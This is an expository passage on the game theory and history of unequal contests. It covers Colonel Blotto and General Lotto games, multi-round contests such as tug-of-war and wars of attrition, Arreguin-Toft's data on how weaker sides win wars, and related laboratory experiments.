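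The situation is different if the loser can destroy some of its income, an option that Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues added to an experiment on production and fighting. When players didn't meet again, the threat of destruction could reduce fighting and leave more to share. A poorer side that expects to lose might therefore protect some of its income by threatening to destroy it. When players met repeatedly, fighting fell considerably because some groups stopped altogether, often after a lot of initial conflict. These groups had to send costly signals before they reached peace.

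### When income becomes strength

If a poorer side catches up in one round and can use its income as resources for the next, it might stay level in later rounds. We can repeat Hirshleifer's model to see whether it stays level, assuming that both sides receive shares of the pool and neither looks ahead.

At γ = 1, a side that starts with 100 units against its opponent's 400 has 124 after the first round, while its opponent has 153. It can now match its opponent's effort, so the two have equal incomes from the second round on. Their holdings shrink if production doesn't replace what they spend on fighting, but this doesn't affect the ratio. As long as γ is below 3, any gap eventually closes completely.

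At γ = 4, the poorer side can close the gap by fighting harder only if the gap starts below about 2.2 to 1. A gap of 2 to 1 falls to 1.9, then to 1.6 and 1.2, and disappears in the fourth round. A gap of 4 to 1 grows to 5.5, then to 8, and eventually settles at about 235 to 1. Equality and extreme inequality are both stable outcomes.

Sides that do look ahead have another reason to fight now, because winning makes it easier to win later. Beviá and Corchón (2010) study this in *Endogenous Strength in Conflicts*, using a two-period contest. In each period, two sides compete for shares of a prize, such as the harvest from a disputed territory. A side's strength multiplies the effect of its effort, as the skill ratio λ does, and the share it wins in the first period determines its strength in the second.

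Let α be the stronger side's relative strength, so that λ = α/(1 - α). In the second period, neither side can gain strength for a later period, so both put in the same effort, as in a single contest, and the stronger side nets α² times the prize. With a prize of 100, increasing its strength from 60% to 61% would raise its net income by 1.21 units, while an increase from 40% to 41% would raise a weaker side's by only 0.81.

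Strength is worth more to the side that already has more of it, so the stronger side fights harder in the first period. Suppose it starts with 60% of the strength, each period's prize is 100, and each side's strength in the second period equals its share of the first prize. The stronger side then spends 51 units in the first period and the weaker side 35. The stronger side gets 69% of the prize, so its strength rises from 60% to 69%. Beviá and Corchón call this an avalanche effect.

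The weaker side nets only about six units over the two periods, compared with 32 if the first period had not changed the sides' strengths. It still fights harder in the first period than it would in a single contest, because it is also defending its future strength. It fights less only when its strength is below about 31%, an example of what economists call the discouragement effect.

The avalanche depends on how much of a side's strength comes from its winnings. Beviá and Corchón also consider the case where part of a side's strength is fixed, so that a country with no share of the territory can still resist. If second-period strength is 10% plus 0.8 times the first-period share, a side that starts with 60% of the strength rises to 62%, but one that starts with 90% falls to 86%. If second-period strength is instead 25% plus half the share, the stronger side loses relative strength from any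 starting point, falling from 60% to 56%, for example.

Carrying winnings forward can have opposite effects. In the repeated version of Hirshleifer's model, it lets the poorer side catch up when γ is low, because the richer side's output goes into the pool and the poorer side has enough resources to fight for it. In Beviá and Corchón's model, the prize comes from outside, and the stronger side has more reason to invest in future strength. A poorer side's prospects depend partly on which model better fits its conflict.

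Beviá and Corchón call their conclusions tentative. Their model leaves out random events and bankruptcy, although they point out that bankruptcy has ended several European conflicts. Ignoring bankruptcy probably favours the weaker side. In the 60% example, that side spends 35 units in the first period and receives only 31, so it would need reserves or credit to follow its equilibrium plan.

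## How can the weaker side raise its chance of an upset?

The weaker side can raise its chance of an upset by putting in more effort or by making the result less predictable. Suppose its performance averages 10 points below its opponent's, and luck varies that gap with a standard deviation of about 6 points. If luck follows a normal distribution, the weaker side wins 5% of the time. It would win 21% of the time if the standard deviation doubled, but only about one time in 2,000 if it halved. The stronger side therefore benefits from reducing the variance.

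The weaker side may even accept a lower average payoff for more variance, if that raises its chance of winning. *Strategic Betting for Competitive Agents* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) gives an example in which one player is certain to finish with $50. The other can finish with $40 for sure, or gamble and finish with $60 or $10 with equal probability. The gamble averages only $35, but it raises the second player's chance of winning from zero to one half. If the players keep their money, the gamble costs the second player $5 on average, so it is worthwhile only if that player values winning at more than $10, apart from the money kept.

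A player who could place any fair bet with the $40 would do even better. It could bet to reach slightly more than $50 and would succeed almost 80% of the time. The stronger player would usually lose, despite being $10 ahead on average, because the weaker player knows exactly what amount to beat. So if the weaker side can gamble this freely, the stronger side has to keep its own effort unpredictable.

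### The General Lotto game

In the General Lotto game, each side chooses a probability distribution for its effort. Any distribution is allowed if effort is never negative and averages no more than the side's budget. Each side then draws its effort from that distribution, and the higher draw wins. Let A be the richer side's budget and B the poorer side's. The two sides are equally skilled, so the poorer side is the weaker one.

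In equilibrium, the richer side draws its effort uniformly from 0 to 2A. The poorer side puts in no effort with probability 1 - B/A, and otherwise draws from the same range. Its average effort is (B/A) × A = B, which equals its budget.

In this equilibrium, the poorer side cannot do better by changing its strategy. An effort of z, up to 2A, beats the richer side's uniform draw with probability z/(2A). Because this probability is proportional to effort, any distribution between 0 and 2A that averages B wins with probability B/(2A). Efforts above 2A waste resources, because 2A is enough to win.

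For the richer side, an effort of z wins if the poorer side has stayed out or drawn less than z, which has probability

(1 - B/A) + (B/A) × z/(2A)

This also depends only on the average, and equals 1 - B/(2A) when the average effort is A. Neither side can do better by changing only its own distribution.

A side with half its opponent's resources therefore wins 25% of the time, and a side with a tenth wins 5%, even though the larger effort always wins in this game, as if decisiveness were infinite. If both sides put in their average effort each time, the poorer side would never win.

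In Wagman and Conitzer's strategy, the poorer side first stakes its whole budget, B, on a fair bet that has probability B/A of raising it to A, the richer side's budget. If the bet succeeds, the poorer side then competes as an equal and wins half the time. The first step resembles bold play, where a side also risks everything to reach a target.

In *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, Kovenock and Roberson (2015) credit Sahuguet and Persico with the result for unequal budgets. According to Wagman and Conitzer, Dulleck and colleagues found the same equilibrium in a study of auctions and proved that it is the only one. In *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, Hart (2008) solved the version where efforts must be whole numbers.

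Sahuguet and Persico (2006), in *Campaign spending regulation in a model of redistributive politics*, studied parties that compete by promising benefits to voters. They found that the party voters think less of has more reason to favour a minority and take everything from some of the others, which leaves it more to offer the rest.

The poorer side can have a 25% chance of winning and still lose resources on average. If it has one unit, the richer side has two, and the winner takes all three, the poorer side will have an average of 0.75 units afterward. In the terms used earlier, this contest is rich-rewarding.

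### Colonel Blotto and the number of battlefields

The Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel proposed in 1921, replaces the average budget with a fixed one. Each side divides its forces among several battlefields without knowing how the other has divided its own. The side that sends more forces to a battlefield wins it, and each side wants to win as many battlefields as possible.

Suppose the richer side has two units, the poorer side has one, and ties go to the richer side. If there are two battlefields, the richer side puts one unit on each and can't lose either. With three, it can't put one on each, so the poorer side has a chance of winning a battlefield.

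In one equilibrium for three battlefields, the poorer side abandons one battlefield at random and splits its one unit at a random point between the other two. The richer side puts one of its two units on a random battlefield and splits the other at a random point between the remaining two. If the poorer side sends a force of z, below one unit, to a battlefield, it wins there with probability 2z/3. Its forces add up to one unit, so it wins two thirds of a battlefield on average, or 22% of the three.

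The richer side can't improve on this either. A force of z, up to one unit, wins a battlefield with probability 1/3 + 2z/3. With two units to divide among three battlefields, the richer side wins at most 7/3 battlefields on average.

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives a formula for cases like this. If r is the poorer side's forces divided by the richer side's and n is the number of battlefields, the poorer side's expected share of battlefields is

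2/n - 2/(n²r)

when r is between 1/(n - 1) and 2/n. Above that range its share is r/2, the same as in General Lotto, and it wins nothing if r is 1/n or less.

| Number of battlefields | Share won with half the opponent's forces | Share won with a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 8% |
| 6 | 25% | 11% |
| 8 or more | 25% | 12.5% |

Additional battlefields stop helping once there are 2/r of them, where r is the poorer side's forces as a fraction of the richer side's. In General Lotto with n battlefields, the richer side's highest draw is twice its average, or 2/n of its total forces. A poorer side with less than that can't match the highest draw even by putting everything on one battlefield. Once it can, the General Lotto solution also works in Blotto. More generally, *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) explains that a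 Lotto solution carries over to Blotto only if a side can combine its random efforts so that they always add up to its budget.

*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a conflict in which both sides can add battlefields before they fight. In the model, the weaker side adds them if the difference in resources is large enough, while the stronger side never does. This fits the table, where a side with a quarter of its opponent's forces gains from a fifth battlefield but a side with half does not.

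These results depend on each battlefield having its own value. Farnam Street's *The Colonel Blotto Game*, a popular account, instead gives overall victory to the side that wins the most battlefields, and concludes that more battlefields favour the underdog. Under that rule, however, a side with half its opponent's forces or less cannot win if the opponent spreads its forces evenly, because winning more than half of the battlefields would take more than half as many troops as the opponent has. A side with 60% of its opponent's forces could beat an even split, but only with at least seven battlefields.

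Extra battlefields may also fail to help the weaker side when the larger force on a battlefield doesn't always win. Under the ratio form with γ = 1, two sides that each want to win as many battlefields as possible do best by spreading their forces evenly. A side with half its opponent's forces then wins a third of the battlefields on average, however many there are. If winning the contest requires a majority of battlefields and both sides still spread their forces evenly, the weaker side's chance of winning the contest falls from 33% with one battlefield to 26% with three and 14% with nine.

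### When one success is enough

The number of battlefields matters much more if the weaker side needs to win only one of them. A city with several gates falls if an attacker gets through any gate, so the defender must hold them all. Economists call this a weakest-link defence.

If each attack succeeds independently with probability q, all n attacks fail with probability (1 - q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

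1 - (1 - q)^n

If an attacker has a 5% chance of winning each encounter (q = 5%), its chance of getting through to at least one target is 23% when there are five targets, 40% with ten, 51% with 14 and 90% with 45.

The attacker doesn't necessarily need more resources to do this. Suppose it has one unit and the defender has 19, both spread their resources evenly, and each attack follows the ratio form with γ = 1. The ratio is 1 to 19 at every target, so q stays at 5% however many targets there are. To keep the overall risk at 5% with 14 targets, the defender would have to reduce q to 0.37% at each one. That would take about 272 units, 14 times what it has.

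High decisiveness can remove this advantage. If the larger force always won, a defender with 19 units could stop every attack by putting 1.36 units on each of the 14 targets, which is more than the attacker has in total.

The calculation also assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If all the gates have the same lock and the attacker either can or can't open it, trying 14 gates is no better than trying one. Partial dependence limits the gain. Suppose the attacker's method is equally likely to be useless or to work 10% of the time. Each attack still has a 5% chance of success on average, but the chance of at least one success in 14 attacks is 39% instead of 51%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many times the attacker tries.

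An attacker can also wait to see which targets the defender has protected. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, 2005) describes this as a second-mover advantage. A government or dominant firm is committed to its past investments, so a guerrilla group or new competitor can attack in a way the defender hasn't prepared for. This gives the defender a reason to keep some resources flexible, even if doing so makes it less effective against the attacks it expects.

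If a weaker side must defend three positions and has only a 5% chance of holding each, it will hold all three about once in 8,000 attempts. It would do much better to avoid having fixed positions to defend, which is roughly what guerrillas do.

### What happened in unequal wars

Arreguin-Toft explained such upsets in a 2001 article. He drew mainly on the Correlates of War, a standard data set, and included only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. As in his later book, he also required the stronger actor to have at least a 5 to 1 advantage in material power, even after he halved its power figure.

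He also excluded a few wars in which the balance of forces moved sharply towards equality before they ended. This makes sense for a study of unequal wars, but it removes some of the best evidence on whether a weaker side can build up its resources while fighting.

The article's appendix lists 197 wars, 196 of them with a recorded outcome. The table groups these by start year and adds the article's figures for how often the two sides used opposite kinds of strategy.

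| Period | Wars won by the materially weaker side | Share of wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 4 of 32 (13%) | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 15 of 78 (19%) | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 15 of 42 (36%) | 16.1% |
| 1950–98 | 23 of 44 (52%) | 22.2% |

Arreguin-Toft divides strategies into direct ones, which target the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect ones, which target its will. A weaker side fights directly when it tries to stop an invading army, and indirectly when it uses guerrilla warfare. He calls the stronger side's indirect strategy barbarism, which he defines as the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially by attacking civilians.

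He predicted that the stronger side would win quickly if both sides used the same approach, because nothing would offset its material advantage. If they used opposite approaches, the war would last longer, and the stronger side's public or elites might lose patience. The materially weaker side did win 63% of wars with opposite approaches, compared to 24% of those with the same approach. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted an average of 4.9 years, compared to 2.7 years for those with the same approach.

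But the choice of strategy can't explain most of the upsets. Among the wars with a recorded strategy and outcome, the two sides used opposite approaches in only 22, and the weaker side won 14 of those. It won 35 wars in which both sides used the same approach.

Strategy doesn't explain most of the trend either. If the weaker side had always won 63% of wars with opposite approaches and 24% of the others, the growing number of opposite approaches would have raised its overall winning rate by only about six percentage points between the first period and the last, but the rate rose by about 40 points. Even when both sides used the same approach, the weaker side won 40% of wars that began after 1949, compared with 20% of earlier ones. Something else must have changed too, such as access to weapons, the strength of nationalism, or how much the stronger countries cared about winning.

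### How reliable is the coding?

Arreguin-Toft counts stalemates and ongoing wars as losses for the stronger side, so the Korean War is an upset in these data even though neither side defeated the other. This coding makes sense if the stronger side was expected to win easily, but it overstates how often the weaker side achieved its own aims.

Outcomes can also change after a researcher records them. The publisher's description of Arreguin-Toft's 2005 book treats the American war in Afghanistan as a victory won within a few months in 2002, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

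The strategies are harder to code than the outcomes. Some wars involved several combinations of strategies, but Arreguin-Toft had to assign one to each war, and he used the final combination if the strategies changed over time. The South African War of 1899–1902, for example, counts as a war with the same approach because it ended with guerrilla warfare against barbarism. He lists Vietnam under opposite approaches in a footnote but under the same approach in the appendix. Recoding one war makes little difference to the totals, but the smaller group has only 22 wars, so a few such decisions could matter.

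His rule for classifying bombing campaigns is a more serious problem. He counts a campaign that accepts civilian casualties as barbarism, an indirect strategy, if it continues after damage assessments have cast considerable doubt on whether it is working. A failing campaign is therefore more likely to count as indirect, which could create part of the relationship between opposite strategies and defeat that he is trying to test.

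In a review of Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, Souva (2007) objects that countries don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, political institutions and leaders all affect the choice, and some of these may also affect who wins. For example, a country with mountains and popular support may choose guerrilla warfare and also have a better chance of winning by any method. In that case, we can't use the higher success rate to predict how a country without those advantages would do with the same strategy.

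Souva also argues that the book doesn't adequately test two competing explanations. Testing whether democracies are worse at such wars would require comparing the political systems of both sides, and testing whether modern weapons helped the weaker side would require knowing which weapons it bought as well as which ones its allies gave it. He adds that the book doesn't report how often guerrilla warfare failed, which a weaker side would most want to know before choosing it.

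Arreguin-Toft acknowledges that even perfect data would show only a correlation, and he uses the Vietnam War to examine the causes more closely. He argues that American forces usually won there when both sides used the same approach and lost when they used opposite ones. He chose this war because it was the best case for a rival theory, which says that big countries lose small wars because they care less about them. The case supports his explanation over the rival one, but it doesn't establish how often his explanation applies to other wars.

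### What an upset leaves behind

Guerrilla warfare can raise the weaker side's chance of victory while making it harder to accumulate resources. Arreguin-Toft points out that guerrillas can't hold particular areas, so they leave their farms, families and towns exposed to the enemy in exchange for time. If the enemy is willing to destroy these, the guerrillas may lose more than they could ever win.

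The stronger side can also lose a war and keep most of its resources. In 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The Americans withdrew in 1973, giving up on an independent South Vietnam but keeping their own territory and economy. North Vietnam's main material gain was the South, which it conquered two years later, and it gained no share of what the United States owned.

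In many of the models in this section, winning brings even less. In Wagman and Conitzer's basic game, the players' chips are worthless after the contest, and forces in Colonel Blotto have no value off the battlefield. Players in such games should use everything they have, but a side that needs resources for the next contest should hold some back. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings* goes further and considers games in which winning lowers a player's chances of winning later, the reverse of cumulative advantage. This may happen to an army that loses its best troops in a victory.

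Attacking many targets raises the chance of at least one success but not the average return per attack. If each attack has a 5% chance of success (q = 5%), each success must still bring in 20 times the resources used in one attack for the weaker side to break even on average. There is also a 49% chance that all 14 attacks fail.

An upset can still help the weaker side if it destroys the opponent's resources instead of capturing them. Suppose a side with one unit faces an opponent with 19, under the ratio form with γ = 1, and a successful raid destroys five of the opponent's units. The weaker side still has one unit, but if both sides then commit everything, its chance of winning the next encounter rises from 5% to 6.7%.

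## Does an early win settle a contest of many rounds?

An army may fight many battles before a war ends, and American presidential candidates compete in one state primary after another. Economists distinguish three kinds of contest with several rounds. In a race, the first side to reach a set number of wins takes the prize, as in a best-of-three tennis match. In a tug-of-war, the first side to lead by a set number of wins takes it. In a war of attrition, both sides keep using up resources until one quits.

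If each round of a best-of-three were a coin toss, winning the first would raise a side's chance of winning the contest from 50% to 75%. When the sides choose how hard to compete, the first win raises that chance by more, because the side that is behind has less reason to try.

### A best-of-three between equals

Suppose two equally skilled sides compete for a prize of 1, and each side's chance of winning a round is its share of the total effort (γ = 1). *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments* (Mago, Sheremeta and Yates, 2012) solves this kind of contest by backward induction, starting with the last round and working back to the first.

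If each side has won once, the third round is the same as the single contest between equals in the first section. Each side spends a quarter of the prize and, after subtracting that spending, gains a quarter of the prize on average.

In the second round, the leader gets 1 if it wins. If it loses, it goes on to a third round that is worth 1/4 to it, so it is fighting for the difference of 3/4. The laggard gets nothing if it loses and the same third round if it wins, so it is fighting for 1/4. Let V and W be these two stakes, and x and y the efforts of the leader and the laggard. The conditions for their best efforts are the same as in a single contest, except that the stakes differ:

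Vy / (x + y)² = 1 and Wx / (x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x/y = V/W. The leader therefore puts in three times as much as the laggard and wins the second round with probability 3/4. If it loses that round, it still has an even chance in the third, so its chance of winning the contest is

3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8

Each side spends 0.16 in the first round, but in the second the leader spends 0.14 and the laggard only 0.05. The laggard cuts its effort because it has little to gain, and the leader can then win with less effort. This is called the discouragement effect. Klumpp and Polborn used it in 2006 to explain the New Hampshire effect, the large influence of an early primary on the rest of an American nomination campaign.

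The effect is weaker when luck plays a greater role. At γ = 0.4, the leader wins the second round only 54% of the time. Prizes for single rounds also weaken the effect, because they give the laggard something to win immediately. If γ is 1 and each round carries a prize worth a quarter of the main one, the leader wins the second round 62.5% of the time.

### What an early win is worth to a weaker side

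We can repeat the calculation for a side that is weaker because it is less skilled. If the skill ratio is λ, the stronger side wins a round with probability λV/(λV + W), where V is now the stronger side's stake and W is the weaker side's. The table shows the results for a prize of 1 and γ = 1. The last column instead assumes that the weaker side wins each round with the probability in the first column.

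| Upset probability at equal effort | Weaker side wins round one | Wins the contest after winning round one | Wins the contest after losing round one | Wins the contest, from the start | Same, with fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 52% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 10% | 0.007% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

In the middle row, where λ is 3, the weaker side becomes a slight favourite to win the contest if it wins the first round. It then needs only one more win, while its opponent needs two. Winning the second round is worth 0.94 to the weaker side and 0.56 to its opponent. The discouragement effect therefore favours the weaker side here, and its chance of winning the second round rises from 25% to 36%.

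But the weaker side is unlikely to get that far. Both sides know at the start that losing the first round would leave it with almost no chance. Even winning that round would lead to a fight that takes a lot of effort, so the weaker side has only 0.18 at stake in round one, against 0.73 for its opponent. It therefore puts in a quarter as much effort as its opponent and wins the round 7.7% of the time. Its chance of winning the whole contest is a third of what it would be if it had a 25% chance in every round.

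### Why leads last

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* proves that in a tug-of-war, a big enough lead makes victory almost certain, even when the leader is still very far from the finish. This holds even though a tug-of-war seems to give the side that is behind a better chance, because each of its wins cancels one of the leader's.

The paper's equations can be used to calculate how big that lead must be. With equal skill and γ = 1, a side wins the next round 81% of the time when it is one win ahead, 97.8% when it is two ahead, and 99.98% when it is three ahead. These figures are the same whether victory takes a lead of four or a hundred. When victory takes a lead of 100 and both sides choose their efforts, the first win raises a side's chance of winning the contest from 50% to about 91%. If the rounds were coin tosses, the first win would raise that chance to only 50.5%.

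Each win changes what the two sides stand to gain from the next round. If the laggard wins that round, it only narrows its deficit, and it would have to keep fighting hard to make use of the gain. If the leader wins, it then faces an opponent that hardly resists.

Because of this, the two sides together always spend less than the prize is worth. Economists call the fraction they spend rent dissipation. In this example, it is 50% for a single round and about 63% for any tug-of-war that requires a lead of two or more to win.

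According to the paper, leads persist because of exchangeability, which means that the order of past wins and defeats doesn't matter. In a race or a tug-of-war, a win followed by a defeat leaves a side in the same position as a defeat followed by a win. An early win therefore counts as much fifty rounds later as it did at first.

The result is different if a side must win a certain number of rounds in a row. One defeat then ends the leader's run and puts its opponent ahead. If the required run is long, both sides keep fighting, and their total effort comes close to the value of the prize.

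A random reset has a similar effect. Suppose the score in a tug-of-war has a 10% chance of returning to level after each round. A leader that needs 30 more wins must get through at least 29 rounds without a reset, and the chance of that is about 5%. The laggard will probably get a fresh start, so it has a reason to stay in. The paper suggests that new technology resets competition between firms in this way, as when smartphones made Nokia's lead in ordinary mobile phones matter much less and digital cameras did the same to Kodak's lead in film.

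The paper's two sides are equally strong, so it isn't clear that resets would help a weaker side. If the weaker side won every round with the same probability q, resets wouldn't change its odds. For every sequence of rounds that gives it a lead of N, a mirror-image sequence gives its opponent the same lead. The two sequences are equally long, so they are equally likely to avoid a reset, and the odds remain q^N to p^N. Resets can therefore help a weaker side that is behind only by changing how hard the two sides try. They also raise total effort toward the value of the prize, so the two sides' combined expected net gain approaches zero.

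### When the budget has no other use

A side discouraged by falling behind saves effort because it can use the resources elsewhere, but some resources have no use outside the contest. An army that doesn't fire a mortar shell in one battle, for example, can only save it for another. In the University of Alberta working paper *Colonel Blotto's Tug of War*, Klumpp (2021) studies a tug-of-war in which each side has a fixed budget that is worthless once the contest ends.

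In the equilibrium, both sides face the same trade-off, as they did in the war on two fronts, so they put the same fraction of their remaining budgets into each battle. The ratio of their resources therefore stays constant, and so does each side's chance of winning a battle. An early win brings a side closer to overall victory but doesn't make it more likely to win the next battle.

Suppose one side has five times the other's budget, γ = 0.5, and a side must get six battles ahead to win the contest. The odds in each battle are √5 to 1 in favor of the richer side, so the poorer side wins 31% of battles. By the gambler's ruin formula, the odds in the whole contest are (√5)⁶ to 1, or 125 to 1, so the poorer side wins the contest 0.8% of the time. Even without a discouragement effect, the poorer side still does badly because it must win six more battles than it loses.

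The fraction of their budgets that the two sides commit depends on the score. With equal budgets, it is one divided by the expected number of remaining battles. That is 1/36, or 2.8%, when the score is level, and 1/11, or 9.1%, when either side is one win from victory. With unequal budgets, the divisor is the number of battles they would expect if the lead were reversed.

| Position, with budgets of 5 to 1 | Share of remaining budget each side commits |
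|---|---|
| Level | 6.5% |
| Richer side one win from victory | 6.8% |
| Poorer side one win from victory | 38% |

What the battle decides explains the jump in the last row. When the poorer side is one win from victory, winning the battle ends the contest, while losing it cuts that side's chance of winning the contest to 20%, because a richer opponent is likely to recover from there. The richer side will probably win later battles, so this one is the poorer side's best opportunity and the richer side's greatest danger. If the richer side is one win from victory instead, the poorer side's chance of winning the contest is only about 0.03% even if it wins the battle, so neither side has much reason to treat that battle as more important than the ones that might follow.

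Klumpp derived these fractions from each side's first-order conditions and checked numerically whether they are best responses. They are best responses only when γ is 0.5 or less. At higher values, they fail when the poorer side is one win from victory. At γ = 1, a side with half its opponent's budget would do better to spend everything on that battle, while a side with a fifth would do better to spend nothing. In the second case, the opponent is about to spend two thirds of its own budget, so skipping the battle would raise the resource ratio from 0.2 to 0.6.

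### Why a weaker side fights on

In the standard war of attrition, each side spends a fixed amount per round until one quits. Suppose one side spends 5 units a round, the other spends 10, and the prize is worth 100. In the equilibrium where both quit at random, each side quits just often enough to make the other indifferent between staying and quitting. The side spending 10 is indifferent when its opponent has a 10% chance of quitting in the next round, and the side spending 5 is indifferent when that chance is 5%. So the side spending 5 quits twice as often, and the side spending 10 wins about two thirds of the time.

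Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, call this a defect of the theory. It arises because the model doesn't let the low-cost side use its advantage, for example by sending a force so large that its opponent has to give up.

In a tug-of-war model, each side chooses its effort in each battle, and the larger effort wins. Losing the war is worse than an endless stalemate, and both sides care less about the future than the present. A later defeat is therefore less bad than an early one, which gives a weaker side a reason to resist even if it expects to lose.

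Suppose defeat would leave the weaker side 100 units worse off, and anything that happens one round later counts for 5% less. If the weaker side is two lost battles from defeat and never resists, its position is worth -100 × 0.95², or about -90 units. Winning the next battle would put it three lost battles from defeat instead of one, a delay worth up to 8.8 units of effort. If its opponent values victory at 400 units, the weaker side puts in no effort 82% of the time and a random amount otherwise, and it wins the battle 9% of the time.

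On average, the weaker side gains nothing by resisting here, because the effort cancels out the benefit of the delay. But it can't stop resisting altogether. If the stronger side expected no resistance, it would attack with almost no effort, and the weaker side would then gain by fighting back.

Both sides fight harder as the weaker side approaches defeat, whereas in the best-of-three both put in less effort once one of them is behind. Putting off defeat is worth at most 5.8 units of effort when it is ten battles away, compared to 9.3 when it is one battle away. Gelder found something similar in 2014 for races with a severe penalty for losing, where the side that is behind may even put in much more effort than the leader.

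A weaker side may also fight for a draw. In some of Agastya and McAfee's equilibria, neither side thinks advancing is worth the effort in a middle range of positions, so the fighting stops there. A side that is losing but just outside this range is more likely than its opponent to win the next battle, because a win would bring it back into the range, where it is safe from defeat.

One application of the model is to colonial wars, in which the colonial power survives a defeat but the defenders may not. If defeat is bad enough for the defenders, they will make almost any effort to avoid it, and the colonial power loses unless it wins immediately. However, the colonial power usually has lower costs, which helps it. The model can predict the winner only if we know how much worse defeat is for the defenders and how much lower the colonial power's costs are.

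### When the winner must pay to hold what it won

Winning a round can also weaken the winner in later rounds. An army that takes a town, for example, has to garrison it, which leaves fewer troops for the next battle. *Games with Costly Winnings* (Nowik and Nowik, 2017) models contests in which the winner of each round must give up some of the resources it needs for later rounds. Its winnings, such as political influence, can't be turned back into resources.

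If both sides have enough resources to cover the fees, each should divide what it has among the remaining rounds in proportion to their value, and then subtract the fee it can expect to pay in the current round. For a side with A units against an opponent with B, the effort is

wA/W - cA/(A + B)

where w is the value of this round, W the value of all remaining rounds including this one, and c the fee.

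A fee for winning can make an early win a disadvantage in the next round. Suppose the sides start with 60 and 30 units and play three rounds of equal value, and the winner of each of the first two is charged 3 units. They put 18 and 9 units into the first round, so the poorer side wins it a third of the time. If it wins, it has 18 units left against 42, and its chance in the second round falls to 30%. If it loses, it has 21 against 39, and its chance rises to 35%.

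These changes cancel out on average. The poorer side can expect to win one round in three, the same as its share of the starting resources, so the fees neither help nor hurt it relative to its opponent. This holds only if both sides start with enough resources. If maintaining each win takes one unit in every later round, the proof for ten rounds requires each side to start with more than 90 units. A side that starts with less might run out before the end.

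The timing of wins can matter more when competitors must maintain what they win for the rest of the contest. Nowik's earlier work on the nervous system modelled nerve cells that compete for muscle fibres and must then maintain the ones they win. Cells that won later did better overall, because they had fewer competitions left in which upkeep could weaken them.

### Experiments

Mago and colleagues tested the best-of-three with a main prize of 100 experimental francs. Their three versions differed in how likely the leader should be to win the second round.

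| Decisiveness (γ) | Prize for each round | Leader's predicted chance in round two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 75% |
| 1 | 25 francs | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 25 francs | 50% |

Mago and colleagues designed the versions to separate two explanations for winning streaks. A leader may try harder because it has more at stake, which they call strategic momentum, or because winning has made it more confident, which they call psychological momentum. Only confidence could give the winner of the previous round an advantage in a third round, where both sides have the same stake, or in the second round of the version with γ = 0.4.

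Efforts fitted strategic momentum, and there was no evidence of psychological momentum. Prizes for single rounds raised effort and more luck lowered it, and both made the contest less likely to end in two rounds, as predicted. Malueg and Yates had found the same kind of momentum in tennis matches between equally skilled players, but they could observe only who won. The experiment measured effort directly, so it is better evidence that a lead changes how hard people try.

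Confidence may still matter in other settings. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) also used a best-of-three contest, but their subjects performed a real task instead of choosing how much to spend, and they found that psychological momentum affected performance. Both results may be right, because people have less control over how well they perform than over how much they spend.

The theory predicted the amount of effort less well. Mago and colleagues' subjects spent significantly more than predicted, and individuals differed a great deal. Overspending matters most for a laggard, whose expected gain is already tiny. In the version without prizes for single rounds, the theory predicts that the laggard will spend 4.7 francs in the second round and net 1.6 on average. If both sides spent twice the predicted amounts, the laggard would still have a 25% chance of winning the round, but it would lose 3.1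 francs on average.

People also keep fighting in a tug-of-war when theory predicts they will ease off. Deck and Sheremeta (2019), in *The Tug-of-War in the Laboratory*, found that subjects often spent less than predicted in the first battle and more than predicted in later ones. Their spending also tended to rise as the contest went on, contrary to the prediction. Since at least one side has lost a battle before every later one, this suggests that a setback discourages people less than the theory predicts.

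Requiring a larger lead for victory, which lengthens the contest, reduced subjects' spending more than a smaller prize or greater impatience did, although Deck and Sheremeta's theory predicts the same reduction from all three. A long contest may therefore discourage people from spending at the beginning, when a weaker side would gain most from an early win, and then lead them to spend too much once they have started.

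## What do repeated checks do to the weaker side's gains?

When two sides compete directly in a performance test, more tests leave less room for luck. For example, an employer might give two candidates several tests and hire the one who wins more of them. When inspectors look for gains that the rules forbid, for example by searching the same smuggler's lorry several times, every violation they miss adds to what the weaker side has. How much the weaker side can build up depends mostly on what happens when an inspection succeeds.

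### How repeated tests favour the better performer

Suppose the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each performance test, the tests are independent, and whoever wins the majority gets the whole prize. With three tests, the stronger side wins all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so it has a 65% chance of getting the prize. That chance rises to 73% with nine tests and 85% with 25.

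This happens for the same reason that many small bets hurt a gambler with poor odds. If the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning each test, it needs about 65 tests to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If its chance of winning each test were 51%, it would need about 6,800.

The weaker side does much better if each test has its own prize. It then wins 40% of the prizes on average, however many tests there are. If 25 tests decide a single prize, its chance of getting that prize is only 15%.

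Additional tests help the stronger side less if the results depend on each other. If the stronger side is ill on the day of testing, 25 tests may reveal little more than one would.

### When only a sample of performance counts

In *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, Avrahami and Kareev (2009) studied contests in which an evaluator sees only a small sample of what each side does. The stronger side would always win if the evaluator saw everything, but with a small sample the weaker side can win occasionally. The weaker side can improve its chances by giving up on some occasions so that it can match its opponent on the others.

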